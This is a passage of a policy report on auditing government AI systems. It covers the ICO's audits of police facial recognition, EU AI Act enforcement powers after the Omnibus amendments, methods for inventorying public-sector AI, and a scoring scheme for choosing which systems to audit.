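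The ICO (2025) explained that its audits concentrate on governance and the use of personal information, "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology". The auditors therefore checked whether the forces had procedures for accuracy and fairness, and did not measure how often the algorithms failed. This kind of audit is legitimate, but its top rating is easy to misread. A chief superintendent welcomed the result as independent assurance and said there had been no false alerts for several years, a claim the auditors had not set out to verify.

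Computer Weekly asked the ICO what the recommendations were, how the forces chose people for watchlists and how they kept unlawfully held custody photographs off the lists. The ICO did not answer these questions.

The limits of the approach became clear within months, when the ICO learned in late November 2025 of bias in the facial recognition algorithm that police forces across the UK used for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), issued on 5 December, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing "that we had not previously been told about this", despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The ICO asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

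The Home Office's report found that in some circumstances the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include members of certain demographic groups in its results, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. A wrong result at this stage is only a lead, but it can put an innocent person under suspicion. The elected commissioners who oversee local forces were blunter than the ICO, concluding that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place", as Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias cooperation on governance* reports.

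The episode shows that the ICO could audit retrospective searches, and talk regularly to the ministry responsible, without hearing about a serious defect in the main national system. It does not prove that the ratings for South Wales and Gwent were wrong, because their audit may not have examined searches of this database, which the published summary does not mention.

The next results, for Essex and Leicestershire, came in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives the ratings:

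| Force | Live facial recognition | Retrospective searches |
|---|---|---|
| South Wales | High | High |
| Gwent | Not in use | High |
| Essex | Reasonable | High |
| Leicestershire | Not in use | Reasonable |

The ICO's *Essex Police* (2026) records that Essex, too, consented to its audit. When the auditors examined the force in November 2025, it had already paused its live deployments over possible bias, after two academic studies it commissioned reached different conclusions. In Leicestershire, which had used retrospective searches since 2015, the auditors recommended better technical training for data protection staff and a written policy on searches of the Police National Database.

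The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that all forces should routinely test for bias, whether it comes from the technology, the training data or the choice of people on a watchlist. West Yorkshire's audit followed in June, again "with its consent", according to the ICO's *West Yorkshire Police* (2026).

By August 2026 the ICO's findings were less encouraging than in its first audit. Its overall report described compliance as inconsistent across five audited forces, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Forces needed clearer senior oversight, better records, proper sources for their images and checks on accuracy and bias. They accepted all 107 of the ICO's recommendations at least in part. Infosecurity Magazine reported that compliance was better for live recognition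 than for retrospective searches. This is worrying because retrospective searches attract less public attention.

Police use of facial recognition was spreading faster than the audits. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* lists deployments of live facial recognition by 14 forces in England and Wales. In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police began trials of handheld facial recognition with 100 officers, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), which campaigns against such surveillance. The ICO had given South Wales and Gwent only informal feedback on this kind of use.

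### Consent or compulsion

The case for consensual audits is partly practical. An agency that has agreed to an audit will not appeal against it, and its staff may speak more freely to someone who has come to help. The auditor can also recommend good practice that the law does not strictly require. The 107 recommendations are evidence for this approach, but a force can accept a recommendation without its most important part, or accept it in full and not yet have changed its practice.

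When an audit depends on consent, however, the agency can influence its scope. An agency that would be embarrassed by a test of its AI system can agree to an audit of its paperwork instead. Consent also encourages limited publication. The ICO's report on the South Wales and Gwent police carries a notice that it is solely for the forces' use, although the ICO published the summary to reassure the public.

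Compulsory powers help most when the auditor already knows whom to ask and what to ask for. The consensual audit of South Wales Police missed the database bias, but an audit under an assessment notice might have missed it too, because the auditor has to specify which documents to see and the people who knew about the defect may not have worked for the force. An information notice requiring the Home Office to provide every accuracy and bias test of the algorithm would have had a better chance of revealing the bias.

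It is also unclear whether the UK's existing reporting duties would have revealed the defect. Organisations must report personal data breaches, but these are security failures such as leaks, and a biased algorithm can work exactly as its operators intend. Organisations must also consult the ICO before starting high-risk processing if they cannot reduce the risk enough, but this duty depends on someone recognising the problem before launch.

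A sensible regulator would use both consent and compulsion. It could start with consent where the stakes are low, and issue a notice where an agency refuses, restricts the scope or has withheld something before. For systems that can lead to an arrest or the loss of an income, compulsory tests should be routine, so that being tested does not suggest guilt. The ICO is willing to act firmly against the police. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, an outside platform. Agencies are also more likely to cooperate voluntarily if they know the regulator is willing to compel them.

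### Clauses for a statute

A legislature that wants to close these gaps could give an audit body the following powers, together with matching duties on agencies and vendors:

1. The audit body may examine any AI system that an agency uses to make, support or prioritise decisions, whether or not the system uses personal data or costs public money.
2. Its powers bind the agency, the vendor, their subcontractors and anyone else who holds evidence about the system.
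3. It may demand documents, logs, contracts and all earlier test results, and may order the agency to produce missing figures, such as error rates for each group.
4. It may run its own tests, with inputs of its choice, on the live system or an identical copy. The agency and the vendor must give technical help.
5. It may enter premises and copy material. Agencies and vendors must record how they trained each version of a model, and preserve those records and the logs once an audit begins.
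6. It may compel current and former staff to attend interviews, and nobody may punish them for answering.
7. It may commission an expert report at the audited organisation's expense, and it chooses the expert.
8. Trade secrets are no ground for refusal, but the audit body must keep them confidential. Security-vetted inspectors examine systems that involve state secrets.
9. An appeal does not suspend the duty to preserve evidence, and the court must decide it by a fixed deadline.
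10. A knowingly or recklessly false answer to the audit body is an offence, whether or not the question came in a formal notice.
11. Anyone responsible for a system who learns of a serious defect must disclose it to the audit body without being asked.

The duty to disclose needs the most careful drafting. It should cover the agency, the vendor and any ministry that runs a shared system, because each may know something the others do not. It could apply when a test, complaint or internal review shows that the system makes markedly more errors for one group or is less accurate than its operators have stated. Fourteen days would be a reasonable deadline, and the notice should also go to every other agency that uses the same version.

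Agencies might stop looking for defects so that they have none to report. The statute should therefore also require regular tests, and set lower penalties for an agency that reports a fault promptly than for one that conceals it or never looked.

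## Using the powers in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 already gives EU countries some of the powers that such a statute would need, but only over systems in the Act's risk categories. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk, and many are government uses, such as judging entitlement to benefits, assessing asylum applications or estimating someone's risk of offending.

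The vendor of a high-risk system must document it, test it and control the quality of its training data. The agency that uses the system must keep logs, put competent people in charge of it and, in most cases, assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. An agency that builds its own system, as the Dutch benefits office did, has both sets of duties.

### Who enforces the Act against public bodies

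Market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. The term comes from product safety law, where these authorities take dangerous products off the market. Each country chooses its own, but for policing, migration, border control, justice and elections, Article 74 requires it to be the data protection authority or a body that meets the same legal conditions, set out in the 2016 directive on police data. The authority may not interfere with courts' judicial work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces the Act for the EU's own institutions.

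Benefits, schools and public employment services fall outside this rule. A country may assign oversight of AI in these fields to a telecoms regulator or to an agency under a ministry. The Act requires every authority to work independently and impartially, but in these fields it does not require the protection against dismissal that a data protection authority has. This weaker standard would apply to benefits, the field in which the Dutch childcare scandal happened.

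Some systems have two supervisors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the only supervisor of vendors that build both a general-purpose model and the system on top of it. Agencies that use such a system stay under national supervision. If a benefits office buys a fraud tool from the company that trained the underlying language model, the national authority can investigate the office but must ask the AI Office to examine the company. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act. Exceptions to the AI Office's sole supervision include systems that police or border authorities provide themselves and systems for the administration of justice.

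### Documents, datasets and source code

An investigation under Article 74 normally starts with the vendor's files. The vendor must give the authority full access to the documentation and to the datasets used to train, tune and test the system, as far as the authority needs them for its tasks. With security safeguards, access can be remote, for instance through an interface that lets the authority's computers query the vendor's.

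Under the Act, the documentation must include signed test reports, the measures the vendor used to look for discriminatory effects, and the system's accuracy for the particular groups it is meant for. This closes a gap in the GDPR, under which a regulator can demand only test results that already exist. Smaller vendors may fill in a simplified form instead, and the Omnibus extended that option to small mid-caps. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society groups that opposed the amendments as a whole, puts the ceiling at 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. A substantial supplier of surveillance or fraud software could fall below that ceiling.

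If the authority still has doubts after reviewing the files, it can use its powers under a 2019 regulation on product safety, which the Act extends to AI systems and to the agencies that use them. It can inspect without warning, enter business premises, and obtain samples of a product and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 of the Act lets it inspect and sample remotely. The power to reverse-engineer software is closer to a power to test than anything in the GDPR. However, legislators wrote it for physical goods, and it is unclear what counts as a sample of a model that runs only on the vendor's servers.

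Source code comes last. The authority has to make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.
2. It has exhausted the tests and audits that it could base on the vendor's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

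Requiring tests before access to code is defensible, since code on its own often proves little, but it lets an uncooperative vendor argue that one more test would have settled the matter. The first condition also allows access only for checking compliance with the Act's own requirements, so an authority that suspects a breach of equality law has to show that the same fault might breach the Act too.

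The Act also does not define "source code", so it is unclear whether the term covers a trained model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that hold what the model has learned. A vendor could argue that numbers are not code. Elsewhere, the Act explicitly allows a notified body, which certifies systems before they reach the market, to obtain access to the trained model and its parameters as a last resort. The text could therefore be read as giving the body that investigates a suspected fault less access than the body that issued the certificate, although that would be odd.

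The European Union did not change Article 74 in the Omnibus, but it did give the AI Office clearer powers than national authorities have. In the cases it supervises, the Office can order a company or agency to provide access to its AI system, explain the system, and retain data and documents.

### What the Omnibus changed for rights bodies

Article 77 covers bodies that protect fundamental rights but do not enforce the Act itself, such as equality bodies, human rights institutions and, in many cases, data protection authorities. Each country had to publish a list of these bodies by 2 November 2024. Ireland designated nine. According to Paolucci's *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act*, Italy missed the deadline. In *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, a legal commentary on the original text, Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025) warn that the article's vague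 wording could lead countries to list quite different kinds of body. On a broad reading, even a consumer authority would qualify.

The Omnibus rewrote what the listed bodies can do:

| | Original wording | Since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the body asks | Whoever holds the documents, including the vendor or agency; it informs the market surveillance authority | The market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the vendor or agency where necessary, without undue delay |
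| What it can ask for | Documentation that exists under the Act | Information or documentation that exists under the Act |
| Which systems | High-risk systems listed in Annex III | No such limit |
| Format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language, machine-readable, by electronic means |
| Testing | On request to the market surveillance authority, if the documentation is insufficient | Unchanged, and for high-risk systems only |

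Anyone who looks up the article should check which version they are reading. *Article 77* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wordings, while the European Commission's *Article 77* has the old text with a notice that it is out of date.

The wider wording gives equality bodies access to few extra documents, because the Act requires hardly any paperwork for systems that are not high-risk. It does help when a vendor decides that its system, though used in a high-risk field, is exempt because it performs only a minor task. Under the original wording, the vendor could then have told an equality body that the right to documents did not apply because the system was not high-risk. Now the body can ask for the vendor's written assessment supporting that decision and dispute it.

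The argument for the new route is that it streamlines access. An equality body with no engineers does not have to work out whether the vendor, a reseller or the agency holds the test results, and a vendor does not receive the same question from nine bodies. Vendors also have more reason to answer the market surveillance authority accurately and in full, because false or incomplete answers to it risk a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. The Act sets no comparable fine for misleading an equality body.

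The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) were broadly in favour. In a joint statement, they backed simpler procedures as long as these did not lower the protection of fundamental rights (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). In their joint opinion, they supported the goal of streamlining cooperation between rights bodies and market surveillance authorities. According to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*, they also wanted the law to make clear that the market surveillance authority's role is administrative and that data protection authorities keep their powers.

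Critics object that the Omnibus makes rights bodies go through market surveillance authorities to get evidence. IHREC's *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter from the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission to the responsible ministry, predicted delays, extra work for authorities that may not have the staff for it, and filtering of the evidence. It also warned that needing another regulator's help to begin would threaten a rights body's independence. EDRi made much the same objection to the final text. The requirement to act "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline, and Article 77 provides no procedure for challenging a refusal.

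Legislators addressed part of this objection. The amended article and its recital leave intact any power that a rights body has under other laws, including any power to question vendors and agencies directly. The effect of the change therefore depends on the body's other powers. A data protection authority loses almost nothing, because it can still use Article 58 of the GDPR. Equality bodies are worse placed. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note that the EU's equality directives never specified investigatory powers for them, and that their powers vary enormously between countries. For a weak equality body, the direct request might have been its only power of this kind.

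Nobody knows how well direct requests would have worked, because the Omnibus replaced the original right six days before it was due to apply on 2 August 2026. The new route looks better when a vendor ignores letters, and worse when the market surveillance authority is slow or close to the ministry whose system is in question. National legislators can make up for most of the loss by giving their equality body its own power to demand documents, which the Omnibus allows. Failing that, the equality body and the market surveillance authority can agree on a maximum response time, as IHREC proposed, and on written reasons for any refusal.

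### When the duties begin

Powers to demand documents are worth little before anyone has a duty to write them, and most of that duty is still to come.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Powers of national market surveillance authorities; rights bodies' requests |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
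| 2 August 2030 | Duties for high-risk systems meant for public authorities that were on the market or in use before the duties began |
| 31 December 2030 | Duties for AI in the EU's large border, migration and criminal record databases, if in place before August 2027 |

The national authorities' powers began on schedule, as SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* had noted they would. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on the same day, but the Omnibus postponed them by 16 months because the technical standards for vendors were late and several countries had not set up their authorities. For now, authorities can use their powers mainly against practices that the Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

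The 2030 deadline was already in the original Act, in the paragraph on systems that predate the duties. The law firm Cooley wrongly lists it as a new deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in general. A benefits office that introduces a newly developed model in 2028 has to comply at once, but one that has used the same model since 2026 has until August 2030, unless the model's design changes significantly before then.

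The exception also covers a type of system rather than each copy, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the unchanged design afterwards under the old rules. A city that buys an existing fraud model in 2029 could receive it without the documentation required for a new product. EDRi warns that this rewards vendors for getting products onto the market before the deadline. The oldest systems, which are often the least documented, will therefore be the last that auditors can examine using the Act.

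### An equality body and a benefits fraud model

A hypothetical case shows how these rules apply together. In March 2028, a national benefits office starts using a newly developed model, bought from a software company, to choose which housing benefit claims to check for fraud. By September, the equality body has received thirty complaints from foreign-born claimants whose payments stopped during a check. It suspects that the model gives foreign-born claimants higher risk scores.

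The equality body writes to the market surveillance authority for benefit systems, which in this country is the telecoms regulator. It asks for five things:

- the vendor's technical documentation;
- the vendor's accuracy results for each group of claimants;
- the instructions that the vendor gave to the benefits office;
- the logs of the model's use;
- the office's assessment of the effect on fundamental rights.

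It explains briefly why it needs them for its work on discrimination. The regulator may already have the results of the rights assessment, because agencies must notify it of the results. The assessment may be incomplete, however. The Omnibus lets an agency refer to its data protection impact assessment for parts of it, and EDRi fears that some agencies will copy in a text about data security and leave out everything else.

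The vendor replies that its model is not high-risk, because it only ranks files and officials make the decisions. The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work, but never one that profiles people, and scoring someone for fraud based on their circumstances is almost certainly profiling. The equality body asks for the vendor's written assessment, and the regulator rejects the vendor's argument.

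When the documentation arrives, it gives the model's overall accuracy but nothing about claimants born abroad. The equality body can now ask for a test if the documents are "insufficient" to establish whether someone has broken the law. IHREC argues that they are insufficient whenever facts such as error rates for protected groups are missing or unclear, or when the body cannot understand the documents in the form it received them. That reading is sensible, because otherwise a vendor could avoid a test by sending extensive documentation that omits or obscures those facts.

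The equality body must send the regulator a request for a test, with reasons. The regulator must then organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler observe that the Act does not specify the kind of test, so the body can probably ask for any. The body should propose a design in its request. For example, the regulator could submit pairs of claims that are identical except for the claimant's country of birth. Draft EU guidance defined close involvement as consultation on the test plan, a contact person during the test and sharing of the results. IHREC wanted a say at every stage, because a badly chosen test would clear the model without answering the question.

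The equality body can also press the benefits office to measure error rates by ethnicity. Agencies often reply that data protection law forbids them to use ethnicity data. Since the Omnibus, an agency may exceptionally use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards. The provision does not require this, so the office can still decline. It also bars the office from passing on the sensitive data, so the equality body would see the error rates but not the underlying records.

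The equality body cannot demand the source code. Only the regulator can, and only on the two conditions in Article 74. The equality body also cannot use the AI Act to obtain the claimants' files, because the office created them under benefits law and not under the AI Act. To find out what happened to the thirty people who complained, it needs their consent, its own national powers or the help of the data protection authority. It must also keep trade secrets confidential, so it could probably publish a finding that the model disadvantages foreign-born claimants, but not the formula that produces the scores.

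If the benefits office had been using the same model since 2026, the letter would have achieved much less. The vendor and the office could reply that the Act's duties do not bind them until August 2030, and the regulator might have no file to pass on. The equality body would then have to rely on national equality law, or ask the data protection authority to use its powers under the GDPR, much as the Dutch authority used data protection law against the childcare benefits model.

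### Police files, migration files and national security

Under Article 78, everyone who applies the Act must protect trade secrets, ongoing investigations and public security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Two more rules cover biometric, policing and migration systems.

When a police, immigration or asylum authority has built its own system, the technical documentation stays on its premises. The market surveillance authority can see the documentation immediately on request or obtain a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it. Vetting can take months, so a data protection authority that takes on this work has to get some of its technical staff cleared before the first investigation. The rule does not apply to systems built by a company, and the authority can demand the documentation for those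 from the vendor as usual.

The other rule covers confidential information about such a system that one national authority passes to another or to the Commission. If disclosing it would endanger public or national security, the recipient must first consult the authority it came from and the agency that uses the system. The police can then object to the disclosure but cannot block it. The exchange excludes sensitive operational data, which might include the names on a watchlist.

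Because of these restrictions, an equality body that suspects bias in a police system now depends on the market surveillance authority, which must weigh security against disclosure. The equality body has no direct access to the restricted part of the EU's database of high-risk systems. IHREC suggested that market surveillance authorities supply detailed summaries or redacted extracts, and that a court could settle disputes. A summary that included error rates for each group would often be enough, because bias shows up in those rates and publishing them rarely helps criminals.

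Article 2 excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, a private contractor that runs a system solely for an intelligence service is exempt, but a police force that uses the same system to investigate burglaries is not. The Act also covers a system used for both national security and ordinary policing. The Omnibus did not change this exclusion.

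The agency usually decides how to describe its purpose, and the Act has no procedure for checking the description. A police force that uses face matching at demonstrations might call the purpose national security when it is closer to public order. In cases decided in 2020, the EU Court of Justice held that a government cannot avoid applying EU law merely by invoking national security. But those cases concerned telecoms companies' duty to hand over data, and the exclusion in the AI Act is broader.

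A market surveillance authority that receives such an answer can still verify the claim that the system is used "exclusively" for the exempt purpose. The purchase contract, the training manual and the list of units with a login may show that ordinary detectives also use the system, and one such use is enough to bring it back under the Act. If the claim holds up, the only outside check left is whatever national law provides, such as a parliamentary intelligence committee or a commission that oversees the secret services.

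## Finding the systems that need auditing

None of these powers helps with a system that the audit body has never heard of. Agencies seldom announce a new risk score, and some do not realise that a tool they have bought counts as AI. An audit body has four main ways to find out what exists:

| Method | Who supplies the information | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Agencies, often voluntarily | Systems that agencies are comfortable showing | Police and fraud systems |
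| Compulsory inventory | Agencies, under a legal duty | Most known systems, including some too sensitive to publish | Bought-in tools; uses that staff don't recognise as AI |
| Survey by the auditor | Agencies, in reply to set questions | The situation across government on one date | Later systems; whatever the agency leaves out |
| Tips | Claimants, staff, journalists | Systems that have already caused trouble | Harm that nobody has noticed |

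Registers, inventories and surveys all depend on what agencies report about themselves, so somebody has to check the answers.

### The Dutch survey and the register

The Netherlands has a public register and a survey to compare it with. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* reports the survey of 70 government organisations, which said in 2024 that they were using or had used 433 AI systems. The full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, lists 120 systems in use, 167 experiments and 141 that had ended. The police used the most, with 23, followed by the employee insurance agency with 10, while 88% of the organisations used three or fewer. About two-thirds of the systems served internal work, such as turning speech into text.

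Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, were in the public algorithm register. That percentage understates the register's coverage of the 120 systems in use, because the 433 include experiments and systems that had ended. But even if all the registered systems were in use, the register covered less than a fifth of those 120.

The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems, including a third of those they considered high-risk. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the results met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal. No organisation reported using a type of system that the EU's AI Act bans, but a few were not sure.

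The organisations rated most of their systems as minimal risk. Ewout Irrgang, the Court's vice-president, pointed out that they assess the risks themselves and have an incentive to choose this rating, since it spares them the stricter requirements. The survey does not show how many organisations chose it for that reason. Many of the ratings are probably right, since some of the tools, such as those that transcribe meetings, seldom cause harm.

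The register grew from 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025 to 1,000 by that September, according to a letter to parliament from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). These totals include municipal entries and simple algorithms that are not AI, so they are not comparable with the 433. The state secretary decided against a legal duty to register for the time being. He preferred to develop standards that an IT auditor could check, and he asked the government's internal audit service to test whether the entries were complete and of good quality.

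Ministries had promised that by the end of 2025 they would register the high-risk AI systems they were using, but progress has varied. By July 2025 the justice and asylum ministries had registered three high-risk systems and had seven left, according to a note from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025). In February 2026 the justice ministry reported that its high-risk systems had been in the register since the end of 2025. The Ministerie van Defensie had two entries in 2025, a dashboard on military readiness and a program that blacks out names in documents.

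The tax authority's entries show why an auditor should not rely on risk categories alone. In June 2025 the Ministerie van Financiën reported that the authority had no high-risk AI systems but 84 "impactful" algorithms, of which it had published 35. The count of zero may be legally correct, because the AI Act's high-risk list leaves out most tax work, but an auditor who searched only that category would miss all 84. The benefits office, whose risk model figured in the childcare scandal, was not due to finish registering its algorithms until 2026.

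### Asking without the power to insist

The EDPS began more informally. Early in 2025 its secretary-general wrote to the EU institutions to ask for what the EDPS slides *AI Preparedness* (2025) call an "informal and high-level mapping" of banned practices and high-risk systems. Each institution worked through a contact person for the AI Act. Participation was voluntary, as EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions* notes, and one aim was to get institutions to start their own inventories.

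The EDPS published the preliminary results that December in its *High-Risk AI Systems Mapping Report in European Institutions, Agencies and Bodies* (2025). Generative AI dominated overall, but other kinds of machine learning dominated among the systems that might count as high-risk. An auditor who chose systems by volume of use would therefore spend too much time on chatbots. The EDPS drew particular attention to policing, borders and justice, and to systems that match people with jobs.

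The institutions reported little profiling. That may be accurate, but they had a reason to report little, because a system that profiles people cannot qualify for the AI Act's exemption for minor tasks. The voluntary mapping showed the EDPS where to look, but the EDPS will have to inspect some of the systems to learn whether the descriptions are true.

A New York City law of January 2018 created a task force to recommend how the city should oversee automated decision systems. The mayor appointed city officials and outside experts to it. The law did not let the task force compel agencies to answer, and it allowed agencies to withhold proprietary information and anything that might interfere with police work. In April 2019 two of the outside experts complained to the City Council that the city had still not given the task force information about the systems it used. The city maintained that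 the task force had to draft general policy, not inspect particular systems.

The final report, in November 2019, made recommendations but did not list New York City's systems. It is hard to judge which rules a city needs without knowing which systems it uses. A 2022 law required the city's agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year.

### The compulsory inventory at the US tax agency

US federal agencies must by law keep an inventory of their AI uses and publish most of it each year. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) inventory grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 active uses in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The IRS did not have to publish 65 of these because they were too sensitive or exempt as research.

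The GAO also searched for uses missing from the inventory by reading documents and questioning the officials responsible. It found that the IRS had left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including by biometrics. The IRS had also left out several purchased tools that criminal investigators use to gather online information and build cases. The officials responsible knew about the inventory but not that it covered contracted AI. The investigators also worried about exposing their methods. The GAO suggested giving sensitive tools a brief entry in the main inventory and describing them in detail in a separate list, which seems a workable model for police forces elsewhere.

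The entries were often poor. The GAO found at least one fault in 62 of them, such as a missing benefit or status. One entry covered three uses of the same model. The IRS had built it to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units had since begun using it to choose returns they suspected of errors. The IRS considered these a single use because their goals were similar. The GAO objected, and its argument is stronger, because a model that is sound for research may be unfair when it is used to decide whom to suspect. An auditor who reads only the original purpose would not know to check whether the later uses are fair.

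Staff cuts made the problem worse. The IRS suspended its quality reviews of entries in early 2025 and accepted some that gave little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Its AI governance team argued that a partial entry was better than none. Such an entry does help auditors find a system, but it doesn't tell them enough to rank that system for audit.

In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), an independent watchdog, examined how the IRS checked the data for the "high-impact" uses in the inventory, meaning those that serve as a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that one of five cases had documents describing the tests, while the other four had no testing documentation.

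Managers told TIGTA that staff had checked the data, and acknowledged that better records would probably improve decisions about risk. They had not made written procedures a priority. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but without records an outsider cannot tell whether staff checked the data carefully, or at all. The IRS accepted the recommendations, said it had already introduced standard procedures, and promised impact assessments for the high-impact uses in operation as of November 2026. The IRS had hundreds of AI uses by September 2026 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

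### Tips and other traces

Tips come from people who have no interest in making the agency look good. A tip started the Dutch data protection authority's investigation of the childcare benefits model. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, complained in a debate that parliament kept learning about such systems from the media, and cited Rotterdam's algorithm for finding welfare fraud. But a system has often been in use for years by the time a journalist hears of it. Claimants can complain about a stopped payment without knowing that a model was involved, so a complaints office should look for clusters of similar cases. Staff know more, and need a way to report that does not go through their managers.

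An auditor can also look for traces that systems leave. In a report on the IRS, TIGTA (2024) recommended using network traffic logs to identify visits to outside generative AI services, which can reveal tools that never went through procurement. The US Agriculture Department listed about 84 AI uses and relied on annual self-reporting. Its inspector general warned that this reliance can create "a false sense of security", according to FEDmanager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*, which also described the department's reporting.

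Changes in public statements can also reveal AI systems. In September 2026 Australia's Department of Social Services disclosed that it was using AI to turn scanned and handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme into text. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, a page that compares successive versions of the department's AI statement, recorded the change the next day.

Auditors can also use traces such as invoices and complaints to make a rough estimate of how complete an inventory is. Suppose an inventory lists 200 systems, and an auditor finds 40 systems through these traces, 30 of which are listed. The inventory then covers about three-quarters of all systems, so the true total is about 267 (200 divided by 0.75). This estimate assumes that the systems the auditor finds are as likely to be listed as any others. That assumption would be doubtful at the IRS, because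 the omissions the GAO found were contracted tools, which are also the ones that leave invoices. The estimate would then overstate the number of unlisted systems.

### Choosing what to audit

An audit body can examine only a fraction of what it finds. The Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine algorithms for its 2022 audit. A simple scoring method can make such choices easier to defend. It gives each system one to four points on five criteria:

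| Criterion | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected per year | Under 1,000 | 1,000–9,999 | 10,000–99,999 | 100,000 or more |
| Severity of an error | Annoyance | Delay or small cost | Weeks without income | Loss of liberty, home or child |
| Reversibility | Corrected in days | Corrected in weeks | Corrected, but debts or other damage remain | Permanent |
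| Vulnerability of the group | Mostly people or firms with advisers | General public | Many people on low incomes | People who depend on the agency and rarely appeal |
| Doubt about the agency's rating | An outsider recently tested the system | The agency has test results | The agency gives reasons but has no tests | No rating, or evidence against it |

The first four criteria describe the possible harm. The auditor adds up their points and multiplies the sum by the points for doubt, because an audit is most useful where the harm could be serious and nobody reliable has checked the system. Scores range from 4 to 64.

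Three invented systems show how this works:

- A benefits office scores 600,000 claims a year for fraud and sends 12,000 to a check that stops payment for eight weeks on average. It rates the system as minimal risk because officials make the final decision. But the payments stop before any official has looked at the claim.
- A child protection agency uses a risk score to decide which 1,500 families to investigate each year. A university tested the current version last year and published the error rates.
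- A tax office runs a chatbot with 900,000 users a year. A wrong answer usually costs the user a phone call. The office has explained its minimal-risk rating but has not tested the chatbot.

| System | People | Severity | Reversibility | Vulnerability | Sum | Doubt | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit fraud score | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 | 4 | **52** |
| Tax chatbot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | **24** |
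| Child protection score | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 1 | **14** |

The fraud score rightly comes first. It is counted as affecting 12,000 people rather than 600,000, because only those sent for a check lose their payments.

The chatbot ranks above a tool that can help separate children from their parents, which looks wrong. The ranking has some logic because another audit of the tool would partly repeat the university's work, but test results go out of date. The auditor should raise the score for doubt to at least 3 whenever the agency changes the model or applies it to a new group. A 3 would bring the child protection tool's total to 42. Any system with four points for severity should also be audited every few years, whatever its total.

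The points are judgements, and adding them treats one step in severity as equal to a tenfold increase in the number of people, which not everyone will accept. The result is most sensitive to the doubt score. If the benefits office produced convincing test results, its doubt score would fall to 2 and its priority to 26, barely above the chatbot's. The auditor should therefore set the doubt score, not the agency. The two can disagree even about a system's legal category. The Dutch justice inspectorate concluded that a tool for predicting reoffending was a high-risk AI system, while the probation service was still examining which of its algorithms the AI Act covered, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026).

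Scores also depend on the information in the inventory, so an audit body should choose some of its targets at random from the systems that agencies rate as minimal risk. If there are 300 of these, and the body reviews 30 and finds that six deserved a higher rating, it would estimate that 20% of the ratings, or about 60, are too low. With so small a sample, though, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. Random checks also weaken the incentive that Irrgang described, because agencies can no longer count on a low rating to avoid scrutiny.

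## Deciding how much access to the model an audit needs

Once an audit body has chosen a system, it has to decide how much access to the model it needs. With too little access, it can't answer its main question. If it asks for more than it needs, it may spend months arguing with the agency or vendor over material irrelevant to the complaint.

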